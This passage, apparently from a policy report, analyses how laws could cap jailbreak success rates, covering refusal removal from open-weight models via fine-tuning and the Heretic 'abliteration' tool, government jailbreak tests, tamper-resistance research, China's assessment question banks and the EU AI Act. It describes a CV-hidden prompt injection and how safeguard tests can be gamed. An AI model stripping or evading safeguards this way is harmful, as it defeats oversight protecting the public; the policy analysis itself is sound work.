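Contracts may shift costs away from whoever is liable by law. AWS already tells Bedrock customers that they are responsible for what their end users enter and for what the models generate. A developer facing fines could ask its customers to reimburse it under their contracts, and a company with 20 employees would have little power to refuse. Lawmakers who wanted the developer to bear the cost would have to restrict such clauses.

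### What each limit encourages

A limit on the deployed system would push small deployers towards the largest providers. A heat-pump company that must show its system has passed will want a model with filters already attached and a test report it can reuse, and a small provider may be unable to offer either. The best remedy is to let deployers rely on earlier test results. If a provider's filters have passed across a stated range of settings and tools, any deployer that stays within that range could count as compliant, and independent filter companies could have their filters approved in the same way. This would reduce the large providers' advantage, though they would still find it easier to pay for the tests.

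Deployers might also make their chatbots refuse more requests. Helm and colleagues tested a very easy fix, putting an example of a refused attack before each user's request. It reduced jailbreaks, but it also cut the share of harmless requests that the models answered from 73% to 41%. The heat-pump company might accept that loss, since almost nobody needs its chatbot for anything but heat pumps, but the provider of a general-purpose assistant could not.

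A limit on the model alone would encourage developers to train more refusals into it, and every customer would get those refusals. AWS already describes safety layers that can't distinguish malicious users from police analysts who read threatening messages or health workers who process notes from a crisis. A provider can loosen an outside filter for one approved customer, but it can't loosen refusals trained into the model unless it has built in a way to switch them off. A security firm that had passed every identity check might therefore still get refusals.

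Developers can build such a switch, as OpenAI did with Astra's two refusal settings, or train a separate version for vetted customers. A model limit could then apply only to the public version. Refusals in the model also keep working when a deployer sets its outside filters badly. But exempting vetted customers would require rules about who counts as vetted, and those rules would cover customers and accounts, which a limit on the model alone was supposed to leave out.

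## Open-weight models, where outside filters are optional

Rules about vetted customers depend on someone being able to turn other customers away. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that power when it publishes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever runs the model then decides whether to put a classifier in front of it, keep logs or ban users, and can also change the model itself.

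### What is left of each layer

Many people use open models through hosting companies, which run a model on their servers and sell access to it. Others run a private copy on their own or rented machines.

| Layer | Open model at a hosting company | Private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | present, unless the host offers an altered version | present until the user removes them |
| Classifiers | only if the host adds them | only if the user adds them |
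| Monitoring and bans | only if the host keeps logs and acts on them | none |
| Repairs | the host can add a filter or change models | the user can ignore them |

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can never repair or withdraw their copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in the same way, because people already had copies.

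Trained refusals are the only safeguard that always comes with a downloaded model, and there are two common ways to remove them. One is to fine-tune the model on examples of complying with requests. The other is "abliteration", which means finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and editing the weights to suppress it.

### The Financial Times tests

In May 2026 the Financial Times (FT) and the AI safety group Alice tested models whose refusals had been removed. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of the FT's article, reports that the FT used Heretic, a tool publicly available on the code-sharing site GitHub, on Meta's Llama 3.3. Heretic removed the refusals in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the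 lethal dose of ricin. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about dispersing chlorine gas in a crowded indoor space and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

The article doesn't report a success rate or whether an expert checked the answers, so the tests show that the refusals were gone but not how much the answers would help an attacker. Still, the contrast with closed products is large. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needed an expert and more than seven hours to jailbreak one for biological misuse.

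An attacker doesn't have to run Heretic himself, because models already altered with it are easy to find. Its creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the FT that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These are his own figures, and one person can account for many downloads. Weidmann also said that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

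Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said Meta assesses what its open models can do before releasing them, and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. That policy limits a model's capabilities, which matter more than its refusals if anyone can remove the refusals.

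### What CAISI compared

Government testers have mostly examined open models with their refusal training intact. In September 2025 CAISI reported on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure one complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

These two figures probably mix results for models alone with results for deployed systems. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models' weights locally rather than using the companies' APIs. That can be true only of the open models, because the American group included GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic keep private.

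But filters are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the American group also included gpt-oss. If the 8% is a simple average over all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. That is far below 94%, so DeepSeek probably trained weaker refusals into its models.

The method is much clearer in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a newer Chinese open model. For the safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models through APIs with their classifiers on, as the public gets them. It downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. The tests therefore compared products that include filters with models that had none added.

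CAISI discloses this and warns that the Chinese companies' own APIs might give different results. Its choice makes sense for measuring what an attacker can get, since an attacker can always download the open model. But the results can't show whether Z.ai did a worse job than OpenAI or Anthropic of training its model to refuse reliably. CAISI could probably have checked this, because it ran its capability tests on versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outside filters off.

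GLM-5.2's result also depended heavily on the kind of request. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose and used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. A 5% cap on the first test would allow one success in 30, and GLM-5.2 would fail the second test under any cap if exploit development counted as forbidden help.

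CAISI did not test altered versions, and it calls its results a "lower bound" on how easily people could misuse the model. Its evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro report no jailbreak tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American test of a later model, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

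### Whether to count alteration

If a law capped the attack success rate of the model alone at 5%, and inspectors tested the model only with prompts, an open-weight developer could pass by training strong refusals that someone else could remove within hours. The limit would do very little against a determined attacker, but it would still do some good, because many small companies build products on open models without changing them, and those products would keep the refusals.

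Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so if inspectors could alter a model before testing it, probably every open model would fail. Closed models would mostly be unaffected by this part of the test, since outsiders can't edit their weights, although some developers sell fine-tuning. The law would in effect ban open releases, including small models that contain no dangerous information.

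Lawmakers could exempt the small models by measuring how useful the altered model's answers are, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could. They gave it a web browser and tasks related to creating biological threats, and separately trained it on hacking challenges. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level.

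Under such a test, gpt-oss passes because it isn't capable enough to be very dangerous. A model with Mythos 5's hacking skill would presumably fail no matter how well it refused harmful requests. The law would then be limiting capability, and resistance to jailbreaks would hardly matter. A ban on the most capable open releases may be the right policy, but a legislature should debate it openly rather than adopt it indirectly through a jailbreak test.

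At least one open-weight developer accepts much of this reasoning. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* jointly for Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework would judge a closed model as its developer deploys it, but an open one by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning. An open model would therefore cross a danger threshold at a lower level of capability. The framework recommends suspending any release that crosses a "red line", but it sets no maximum jailbreak rate.

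### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A limit that counts alteration would be less of a ban if developers could make safeguards that are hard to remove. Some researchers train finished models to resist tampering, and they often report that these defences hold for thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. But Casper and colleagues found that the best of these defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open models and variants with nine kinds of tampering and also found current defences of this type largely unsuccessful.

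A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that attackers have less to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) searched training documents for terms associated with biological threats. The stricter version of the filter dropped every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training set. The milder version used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

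The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology by fine-tuning the models on relevant text. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But the models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, and an attacker could do the same by connecting the model to a search engine. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

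These were small models of 6.9 billion parameters, and the team tested them with harmless questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. The 10,000-step figure also comes from the defence's inventors, whose later survey warns that such figures tend to fall when others test the defences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give some reason to expect the method to work on larger models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual words and word pieces instead of whole documents. The effect grew with model size, and in their largest models, learning medicine took 7,000 times as much computing.

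Casper and colleagues report that one version of training-data filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. They also doubt that filtering suits dangerous abilities closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to network defence. A developer could leave out most papers on enhancing viruses and still have a good general assistant, but a model trained without material on software flaws would be poor at programming. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the FT that removing dangerous material could also leave a model too "naive" to recognise malicious use.

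A law could count alteration without banning every open model if it required that removing the safeguards cost at least a set amount. But that cost now seems very low. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, far below FAR.AI's lower bound for finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. A $1,000 minimum would probably rule out even a well-filtered small model, unless the dangerous training text was expensive to collect. Casper and colleagues say nobody yet knows how much of an obstacle collecting it is.

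### Hosting companies as the regulated party

A limit on the deployed system would still let developers release open weights legally, and would apply to the companies that run the models for others. Each host would have to show that its service met the limit, and could add classifiers, keep logs and ban customers, as developers of closed models do. A host could hardly sell public access to a model altered with Heretic, because the service would fail an inspector's test. Developers can help hosts by publishing a ready-made classifier with the weights.

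This would reach more misuse than one might expect, because the largest open models don't run on an ordinary laptop. CAISI used data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. Tse and colleagues therefore think the risk of misuse from private copies of frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. A novice who wants the strongest open model would usually need someone else to host it, though he could run a smaller altered model at home.

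A company that only rents out computers, unlike one that sells a model's answers, may never see the prompts. A customer can rent a server, load an altered model onto it and use it alone. If the law treats that customer as the deployer, an attacker is responsible for testing his own service, and he won't do it. If the law makes the rental company responsible, the company has to inspect what its customers run. Attackers could also use a host in a country without the limit.

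Sites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, would need separate rules because much of their work is passing on files. They could remove altered copies or check who downloads a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues say such platforms struggle to find models that break their rules. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. GitHub defended hosting code that could be used to develop malware or exploits, arguing that such code has educational value and is a net benefit to the security community.

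Hosts would also have to test models they know little about. NVIDIA calls testing "at both unit and system levels" essential before deployment, but its model catalogue lists Kimi K3's training and testing data as "undisclosed".

### Is open release worth the risk?

Defenders of open weights point out that a near-ban would eliminate much more than a few convenient products. UK AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that organisations can run open models privately, adapt them and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. A bank, for example, can run a model on its own machines so that no outside company reads its traffic. Tse and colleagues add that open models reduce the power of a few large companies and serve languages that those companies neglect. Researchers also need the weights, and much of what we know about jailbreaks comes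 from open models.

Defenders also argue that an open release often adds little danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this approach assessing "marginal risk", the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the company's biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

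That argument is fair for a single release but weaker for a series, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each added 5% to the risk, each increase would look minor, but the total risk would rise by 63%. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want developers to review the cumulative trend.

The critics mainly argue that nobody can undo a mistake. If GTG-1002 had run an open model on its own servers, no AI company would have noticed the thousands of requests or banned the accounts. Altered open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

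The effect of a limit on closed products depends partly on how soon open models catch up. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the leading open models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released 4 months earlier on short tasks, and one released almost 7 months earlier on long simulated attacks. UK AISI considers the result on long attacks weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations. It tested only two open models and says the estimate can't be extended to other capabilities. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind on a broader mix of subjects.

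If these estimates hold, a strict limit that covered only closed products would keep a given hacking ability from the public for well under a year. That delay could still be useful, because defenders with access to the closed models could fix flaws in the meantime. But UK AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated corporate attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

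An open-weight developer can also give defenders time by delaying the release of the weights. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While a model is available only through its developer's API, a limit on the deployed system applies to it as it does to a closed product. Once the weights are published, the same limit covers only the companies that host the model.

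## China's numeric test for generative AI services

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, but before they offer a chatbot to the public in China, they must go through a safety assessment with numeric pass marks. This assessment is the closest thing to a numeric jailbreak limit in use today, but its questions are mostly about politics and discrimination, and it doesn't require any jailbreak attempts.

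The duty comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, a regulation in force since August 2023. According to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), it requires assessment and registration for systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The numbers come from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, which first published them in final form in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect in November 2025, kept them (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

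### Question banks and pass marks

The provider, the company that offers the service, writes three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. The largest is used to check whether the model's answers contain any of 31 listed risks, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination or leaking trade secrets. Another contains questions the model should refuse, and the last contains questions it should answer, many of them on sensitive subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs".

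| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for software checks | at least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

A model can therefore give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass the first part. An average over many subjects can also hide a complete failure in one of them. The largest bank needs only 50 questions about promoting terrorism. If the bank has 2,000 questions, a model that answers those 50 badly and the rest well scores about 97.5%. The bank of questions to refuse needs only 20 on terrorism out of 500, so a model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would still refuse about 96%. A model that failed on terrorism in both banks would probably pass both parts.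 A limit meant to prevent help with weapons would need a separate pass mark for each subject.

The 31 risks do not include weapons, although a question about weapons might count under terrorism or national security. In 2024 TC260 told providers to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological and chemical weapons, but set no numeric limit for this. The 2025 standard omits that passage.

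A model can also pass by chance. If it wrongly answers 6% of the questions it should refuse, and the provider tests it on 300 of them drawn from a bank of several thousand, it has a little more than a one-in-four chance of passing. Neither document limits how many samples a provider may draw, and with three samples the chance of at least one pass is about 60%.

### What the numbers apply to

The 2025 standard applies the 90% mark to "model-generated content", which it defines as the model's original output before any other processing. An output filter therefore can't help a provider reach 90%. It is less clear whether an input filter can, because the model produces nothing to score if the filter blocks the question. The refusal rates also apply to the model. In 2024 the duty to refuse extreme questions was listed among the service measures, with input checks and suspensions, but the 2025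 standard lists it among the requirements for the model's output.

The provider must still use filters (keywords, classifiers or similar tools) to detect harmful input, and must suspend users who keep sending it. The assessor checks these measures mainly by reading documents and published rules. The standard covers the model, the filters and part of the wider service, but sets a minimum success rate only for the model. It also bars training data from any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and requires at least 96% of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items to be acceptable.

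As written, this favors changes to the model over filters, but that could reverse depending on who runs the test and how. Under the 2024 document, the provider tests its own service or hires an agency, and three responsible people sign the report, including the company's legal representative. A provider that misses a requirement can explain why another measure works equally well, or how it plans to comply. The report then lists the requirements as "partially met", so missing a pass mark doesn't automatically lead to rejection.

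Officials also test models themselves. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had put ByteDance, Alibaba and others through a mandatory review (quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*). An employee of one AI company said the tests took months of trial and error, according to The Decoder. If officials put their questions to the ordinary chatbot, they test the product with its filters, whatever the standard's definition. A provider could then fix a failure overnight by adding a keyword to the filter, which is much cheaper than retraining the model.

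ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* concluded that chatbots that pass the review probably combine training in "core socialist values" with a keyword filter.

### Why passing is not resisting an attacker

The standard mentions adversarial attacks only as something providers must monitor for once the service is running. The assessor checks for a detection plan and logs but doesn't attack the model. A provider may include jailbreaks in its question banks but doesn't have to. The model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to produce illegal content, but a good jailbreak hides its purpose.

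The provider also knows the questions in advance, because it wrote them. The 2025 standard suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model and then testing again. It doesn't require a separate bank for the final assessment, so a provider could train its model on the questions it will later sample. A high score would then show that the model had learned those questions, but would be weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

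Officials can use questions the provider hasn't seen, which makes their review harder to prepare for. Companies seem to prepare well beyond the written minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* cites a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. Agencies now help companies pass, much like exam tutors, according to a later Journal report quoted by 9to5Mac (2025). But even a very large bank of plain questions doesn't test how a model responds to an attacker who changes his prompt after every refusal.

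DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, yet its downloaded models did badly in CAISI's jailbreak tests. This suggests that a developer can take this kind of testing seriously and still release a model that is easy to jailbreak. DeepSeek's own service might still pass the Chinese assessment, since CAISI used different questions and tested the models without the service's filters.

In 2024, TC260 told providers to take measures such as suspending service after three harmful inputs in a row or five in one day. Suspensions might slow an attacker down, but only inputs the service recognises as harmful count, so well-disguised attempts could continue. The 2025 standard lets each provider choose the limits, which it has to announce to users.

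### A ceiling on refusals

The best feature of the Chinese test is probably that it includes both questions a model should refuse and questions it should answer, so a model can't pass by refusing everything.

The choice of harmless questions is also sensible, because the Chinese question bank concentrates on subjects that a nervous developer would be tempted to make its model refuse, such as ethnicity and the political system. A Western equivalent might include ordinary questions about viruses and software flaws, and allow the model to refuse at most one in twenty.

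But if the numbers apply only to the model, the ceiling on refusals doesn't cover questions blocked by the filters. A keyword filter that blocked every question naming a party leader would stop many legitimate questions, which a test of the whole product would count but a test of the model would not. The standard also sets no ceiling on mistaken suspensions, so a historian whose questions keep triggering the input filter could lose access without affecting the provider's score.

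The test has an exception for specialised models. If a model serves one field, the provider can leave unrelated subjects out of the bank of questions the model should answer, but must include them in the bank of questions it should refuse. A heat-pump chatbot could therefore decline to discuss Chinese history without failing the test. This seems a reasonable way to avoid punishing small deployers for narrow products, and it could work equally well in a jailbreak law.

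### Filing a model or registering an application

In China, a provider's duty depends on what it does with the model. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by a company that sells help with the procedures, describes two routes. A provider must file its service if it developed or fine-tuned the model, or runs it independently. If its application only calls a model that has already completed filing, it registers the application instead. A company that downloaded an open-weight model and ran it for the public would therefore have to file, even if it had done no training.

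Providers submit their algorithms to the central CAC and separately file the generative AI service with its provincial branch, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Local authorities also handle registrations, which seem to be the lighter procedure because the underlying model has already been through filing.

Registrations are growing faster than filings. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. By the end of October 2026, there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, according to ABC Color. Separating registration from filing spares many deployers from assessing a model they can't change, but the developer's original assessment would not cover a deployer's system prompt.

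The 2024 document also requires a provider building on someone else's foundation model to use one that has completed filing. The 2025 standard has no such clause, but providers still have an incentive to use a filed model because an application qualifies for registration only if its model is on file. A deployer would presumably find it much harder to offer an unfiled foreign model to the Chinese public.

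### How binding the numbers are

The catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists it as a recommended national standard, so its numbers are not legally binding on their own. The 90% threshold is in the main text, but the 95% and 5% refusal thresholds appear only in an appendix of methods "for reference".

In practice, a provider that needs the CAC's approval probably can't ignore these documents. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the 2024 document as setting the standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures. But CSET, the American research centre that translated the 2025 standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

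The test does not appear to have been revised in 2026. TC260 began work on three recommended cybersecurity standards in June, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. In July, China's planning agency called for faster progress on a general AI law, which could give the test's numbers a firmer legal basis.

### How the services behave in use

For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders asked three Chinese chatbots the same questions in simplified Chinese, with the accounts' location set to New York. When asked about the legitimacy of one-party rule and the current leadership, the chatbots repeated official language word for word. Such replies would presumably count as answers in the Chinese test, so its limit on refusals does not stop a chatbot from answering with propaganda. A law on weapons help would have a similar problem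 if a model could meet the law's limit on false refusals by giving vague or useless answers.

Services can also change quickly without a new model. Fortune (2025) reported that Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao stopped answering questions about photographed test papers during the national college entrance exam in June 2025. Qwen said the function was frozen from 7 to 10 June. The 2025 standard calls for a new in-house assessment after important model updates but not after changes to filters, so a provider could loosen its filters after passing.

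The authorities therefore also police services already in use. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the companies behind several chat apps, including Zhumengdao, because the apps' virtual characters had produced vulgar content, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The same article describes TC260 guidance from September 2025 that sets numeric triggers for reporting failures in a live service. A provider must immediately report serious incidents, such as grave violations of socialist core values or large data leaks, if five occur within 24 hours or more than 10,000 users are affected. A jailbreak law could set a similar trigger for successful attacks on a live service, but it would count only the attacks the company noticed.

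## The European Union: duties for models and duties for systems

The European Union's AI Act sets different duties for AI models and AI systems, but it has no pass mark like China's. In practice, a developer can meet much of its duty for a model by putting filters and account checks around it.

### What counts as a model and what counts as a system

Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform many distinct tasks and be built into many different products. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose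 AI models* from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

Recital 97 of the Act calls a model an essential component of a system. Recitals give the reasons for a law and are not strictly binding, but European courts rely on them heavily. A system's other components can include a user interface, databases, and steps that process the model's inputs and outputs. ChatGPT would therefore be a system, with GPT-6 Astra as its model and a classifier that checks Astra's answers as another component. But *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds no clear legal boundary between models and systems. The probe that reads Claude's internal signals could plausibly count as part of the model or as a separate component of the system.

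Two articles matter most for jailbreaks.

| | Article 15 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | high-risk AI systems | general-purpose AI models with systemic risk |
| Who must comply | the system's provider | the model's provider |
| Main duties | an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | evaluation with adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |
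| Numeric jailbreak limit | none | none |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

High-risk systems include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, that is specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

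The nerve-agent question from the start of this report therefore falls mainly under Article 55. A general chatbot does not become a high-risk system just because someone could misuse it to build a weapon.

### Article 15 and the case for testing parts

Suppose a company builds a tool on a rented model to rank job applications, and an applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to put him first. The cybersecurity rule in Article 15 requires the tool to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its output by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Nolte and colleagues think jailbreaks also fit best under this rule. The Act's separate rule on robustness covers unintended errors and faults.

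The choice of rule matters a little because a system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly lower standard for attacks, because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own mistakes. The wording on attacks also fits jailbreaks imperfectly, since the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is often a paying customer who is authorised to use it.

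Article 15 applies to systems, but most research on attacks tests models. Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results to assess the system. They base this on a passage that lists the parts technical measures should protect, such as the training data, the model and its inputs.

For jailbreaks, separate tests would be a poor method on their own because they don't show how much the failures of different filters overlap or whether the parts are connected correctly. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions can depend on one another, and suggest formally describing the evaluation of a whole system. The duty concerns the system's performance, so it doesn't seem to prevent a regulator from also asking for an end-to-end test.

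Article 15 also requires measures to "prevent, detect, respond to" attacks. Detection and response can happen long after the system gives an answer, so a provider could reasonably count account monitoring and quick repairs towards compliance. A duty on systems can therefore extend to the whole service.

### How filters can satisfy a duty on models

Article 55 is short, and the details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies sign the Code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the article, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to providers of models "and not AI systems". But under the same paragraph, providers are also to consider the system around the model, including other software the model may run in, because this affects how well the safeguards work.

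Companies that sign must put in place safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking and hostile fine-tuning as examples. The Code's examples of safeguards cover all three units that a jailbreak limit could use:

- cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, which change the model itself;
- monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, which adds filters to the product;
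- limiting API access to vetted users, or widening access in stages, which involves the whole service.

A developer can therefore meet its duty for the model by adding safeguards to the system around it. Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, and under these rules the company could have relied on the lower figure without retraining the model.

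This arrangement separates who has to comply from what the test covers, two choices that are easy to confuse. The model's developer has to comply, but its filters count toward compliance. That seems better than a limit that ignores filters or one that makes small deployers pay for the tests.

The robustness a developer needs also depends on how it releases the model. If it offers a closed model only through its own API and doesn't sell fine-tuning, outsiders can't easily alter the weights, so jailbreaks are the main concern. For an open-weight developer, hostile fine-tuning matters at least as much as jailbreaks. The Code also treats keeping the weights private at first as a safeguard, which would cover a staged release like GLM-5.3's.

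Models that reach the public by several routes, such as OpenAI's, which are also available through Microsoft, are harder to judge. The Code encourages developers to cooperate with licensees and to consider software they can reasonably foresee. But it only requires them to document what they know about how others build the model into systems. It's unclear whether the Code would require OpenAI to test Microsoft's filters too.

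The Code deals better with another problem, since a developer would gain very little by selling a dangerous model under a second name with a weak filter. Under the Code's glossary, one model can have many versions, including ones with different safeguards. An assessment of systemic risk has to consider the most advanced versions, the widely used ones, and those with few or no safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would probably count as two versions of one model, so Anthropic would have to explain to the regulator how their safeguards differ.

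### What the regulator and outside testers get to see

Before a company releases a model, it has to send a report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. For the 2025 Claude experiments, the report would include something like both success rates, 86% and 4.4%. But the Commission's Code doesn't require a success rate, and a company may estimate the risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

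The company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them. One developer could adopt a 5% cap on successful jailbreaks and a competitor could choose 20%, or both could set criteria that don't use a percentage. Both would have to leave a safety margin in case someone gets around the safeguards.

The more a company relies on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. Refusals matter less in a model that isn't capable enough to help with a weapon, but if a model could give real help and only a classifier prevents this, the classifier needs a much harder test. The company has to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has defeated them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

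Companies must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the strongest version of a new model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. That would let an outsider measure both the model and the product, which FAR.AI could not do for Fable 5. A company may not take legal action, or technical action such as banning accounts, against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. It also may not train its models on evaluators' test prompts without permission, which partly addresses the MLCommons researchers' worry about keeping their prompts secret. But the company still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so it may have some influence over who tests its safeguards.

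After release, a company must keep monitoring the model, including inside its own products. If the model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must file a first report within five days of learning that the model was involved. The final report must explain which safeguards failed or how attackers got around them. In a case like the GTG-1002 campaign, the regulator would learn much more from that explanation than from a jailbreak score. But the Code sets no maximum time for noticing attackers or banning their accounts, so failing to detect attacks for two weeks would not in itself break a rule.

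### When a company that changes a model becomes its provider

A company that fine-tunes a model might change how well the model refuses harmful requests, so the law needs a rule for when that company acquires the developer's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the company acquires them only in exceptional cases, when the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the one-third figure as indicative. The underlying test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

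Companies that can't estimate how much computing was used to train the original model can use fixed thresholds instead. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives these as a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

These thresholds are far above what it takes to undo safeguards. By a common approximation, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, with 300 million tokens of biology text. That works out as

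6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

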